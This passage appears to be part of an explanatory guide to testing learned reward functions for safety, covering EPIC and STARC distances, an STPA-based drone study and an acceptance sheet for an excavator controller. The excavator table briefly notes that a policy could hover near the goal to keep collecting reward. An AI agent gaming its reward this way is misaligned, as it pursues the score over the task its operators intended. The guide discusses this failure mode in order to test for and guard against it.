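The bound holds even if the dynamics change, but it is loose. Suppose every step earns −1 or 1, so that ‖R‖ is at least 1, and take γ = 0.99, K = 10 and D = 0.02. The bound is then at least 320, although the discounted returns of two policies can differ by at most 200.

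EPIC can still detect faults that retraining would miss. In one small grid, two rewards led to the same best policy when every move worked as intended, but to different ones when the agent could slip towards a cliff. The EPIC distance between the two rewards was 0.27. But the result depends on the test set. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that was correct everywhere except near one distant spot, where it gave more reward than the real goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 over expert runs and 0.397 over a mixture of expert and random runs. Policies trained on Mirage did as badly as those trained on the demonstration rewards.

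Another weakness of EPIC, according to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), is that it evaluates learned rewards outside the data they were trained on, where their values are inaccurate.

STARC distances, which Skalse and Abate used to study wrong models of the expert, come with a stronger guarantee. Suppose one policy is replaced by another that scores at least as high under the learned reward. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) prove in *STARC* that the true return lost, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns, is at most a constant times the distance. They also prove a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some replacement of this kind is harmful, though training may not find it.

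Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. In a simulated robot arm, where the distance had to be estimated from samples, the estimate for two equivalent rewards was 0.90 instead of 0. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, so they can help to rank candidates, but a reviewer could not use them to set a pass mark.

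To compare safety penalties, the reviewer has to calculate the distance between the whole rewards (task reward minus penalty). Both measures ignore scale, so comparing the penalties alone would give a distance of 0 between a penalty for hitting a cyclist and the same penalty made a thousand times smaller.

Outside benchmarks, the true reward is usually unavailable, so the reviewer can only compare candidate rewards with each other. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a large group of similar rewards is more likely to be correct, because several methods have reached the same answer. That argument is weak when all the methods used the same data, because any gaps in the data affect every candidate. Disagreement between candidates is more informative, because it shows where the data did not determine the penalty.

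### Using a hazard analysis to choose the tests

All of these tests depend on someone listing the right hazards. *System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) is an established way to make such a list. It treats accidents as failures of control, and asks how each control action could cause harm by being absent, unnecessary, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, adapted it to trained policies as follows:

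1. List the losses to prevent, the hazards that could cause them and the limits the system must respect.
2. Divide the job into phases, such as take-off, obstacle avoidance and landing.
3. Train one policy for the whole job, then test it on each phase separately.
4. List the unsafe actions possible in each phase.
5. Add disturbances such as wind, sensor noise and delayed controls, and find out which of them lead to those actions.
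6. Set limits on where the policy may operate, change the training to fix the faults, and repeat from step 2.

They applied this to a simulated delivery drone that had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. The table shows how often it got past a tree.

| Wind (m/s) | Success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

The drone broke the 0.25-metre limit even in still air, where it succeeded every time. A test that recorded only success would have missed the violation. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, success fell to 90%. The main fault was steering by the wrong amount.

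The evidence doesn't support Senczyszyn and colleagues' conclusion that the drone is safe to use in conditions close to its training, with wind up to 4.5 m/s. The drone had already broken their own limit on separation, and if the 95% figure comes from 20 runs, like their other tests, the true failure rate could be as high as 22%. They then added training in wind and a penalty for flying too close, but don't report the results. They also acknowledge that the method can't guarantee finding every hazard, and that a real drone may fail in ways the simulator doesn't reproduce.

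The drone's reward was hand-written, but testers can use the same list of unsafe actions and disturbances to check a learned penalty. They can stage two runs for each unsafe action, one with it and one without, and train new policies under each disturbance. If the list includes a late turn near a tree as an unsafe action and wind as a disturbance, the penalty should be higher for a late turn than for an early one, and new policies trained in wind should turn early enough.

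### An acceptance sheet for the excavator

Suppose a company wants to use the penalty from Agarwal and colleagues to train a controller for a real excavator. Many of the tests are missing, but the company can work out some of the results from the penalty's design alone.

| Hazard | Evidence in the data | Staged hazards | Retraining | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting or toppling a pole | Few infractions by the experts; records from 33 other operators not used for fitting | Not done | Infractions of all kinds fell from 35 to 0; no repeat runs reported | Penalise the simulator's own infraction count |
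| Hitting other equipment | As above | Likely fail: training counts a collision the same as one touched pole | As above | Larger hand-written penalty; stop the machine on contact |
| Swinging the bucket over a person | None | Certain fail: the five readings are the same with or without the person | Not possible with these readings | Exclusion zone with its own sensor; no automatic operation with people inside |
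| An obstacle in a new place | None: one start, one goal | Not done | Not done; the policy cannot detect obstacles | Operate only in the surveyed layout; add obstacle sensors |
| Hovering near the goal to collect reward | None | Fail on paper: hovering can earn more than arriving | Not reported in 500 episodes; longer training not done | End the reward for waiting; add a bonus for arrival |

The reviewer should reject this penalty as the only protection on a real machine. The third row is reason enough, because retraining can't make up for a missing input.

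The first row would take little work to complete. The records of the other 33 operators should contain real infractions to use as staged hazards, and 14 training runs of the original length would take less than three days on the study's computer. If the penalty passed both tests and did better than a plain penalty on the infraction count, the reviewer could accept it for avoiding poles in that one layout, but hand-written rules would still have to protect people and equipment.
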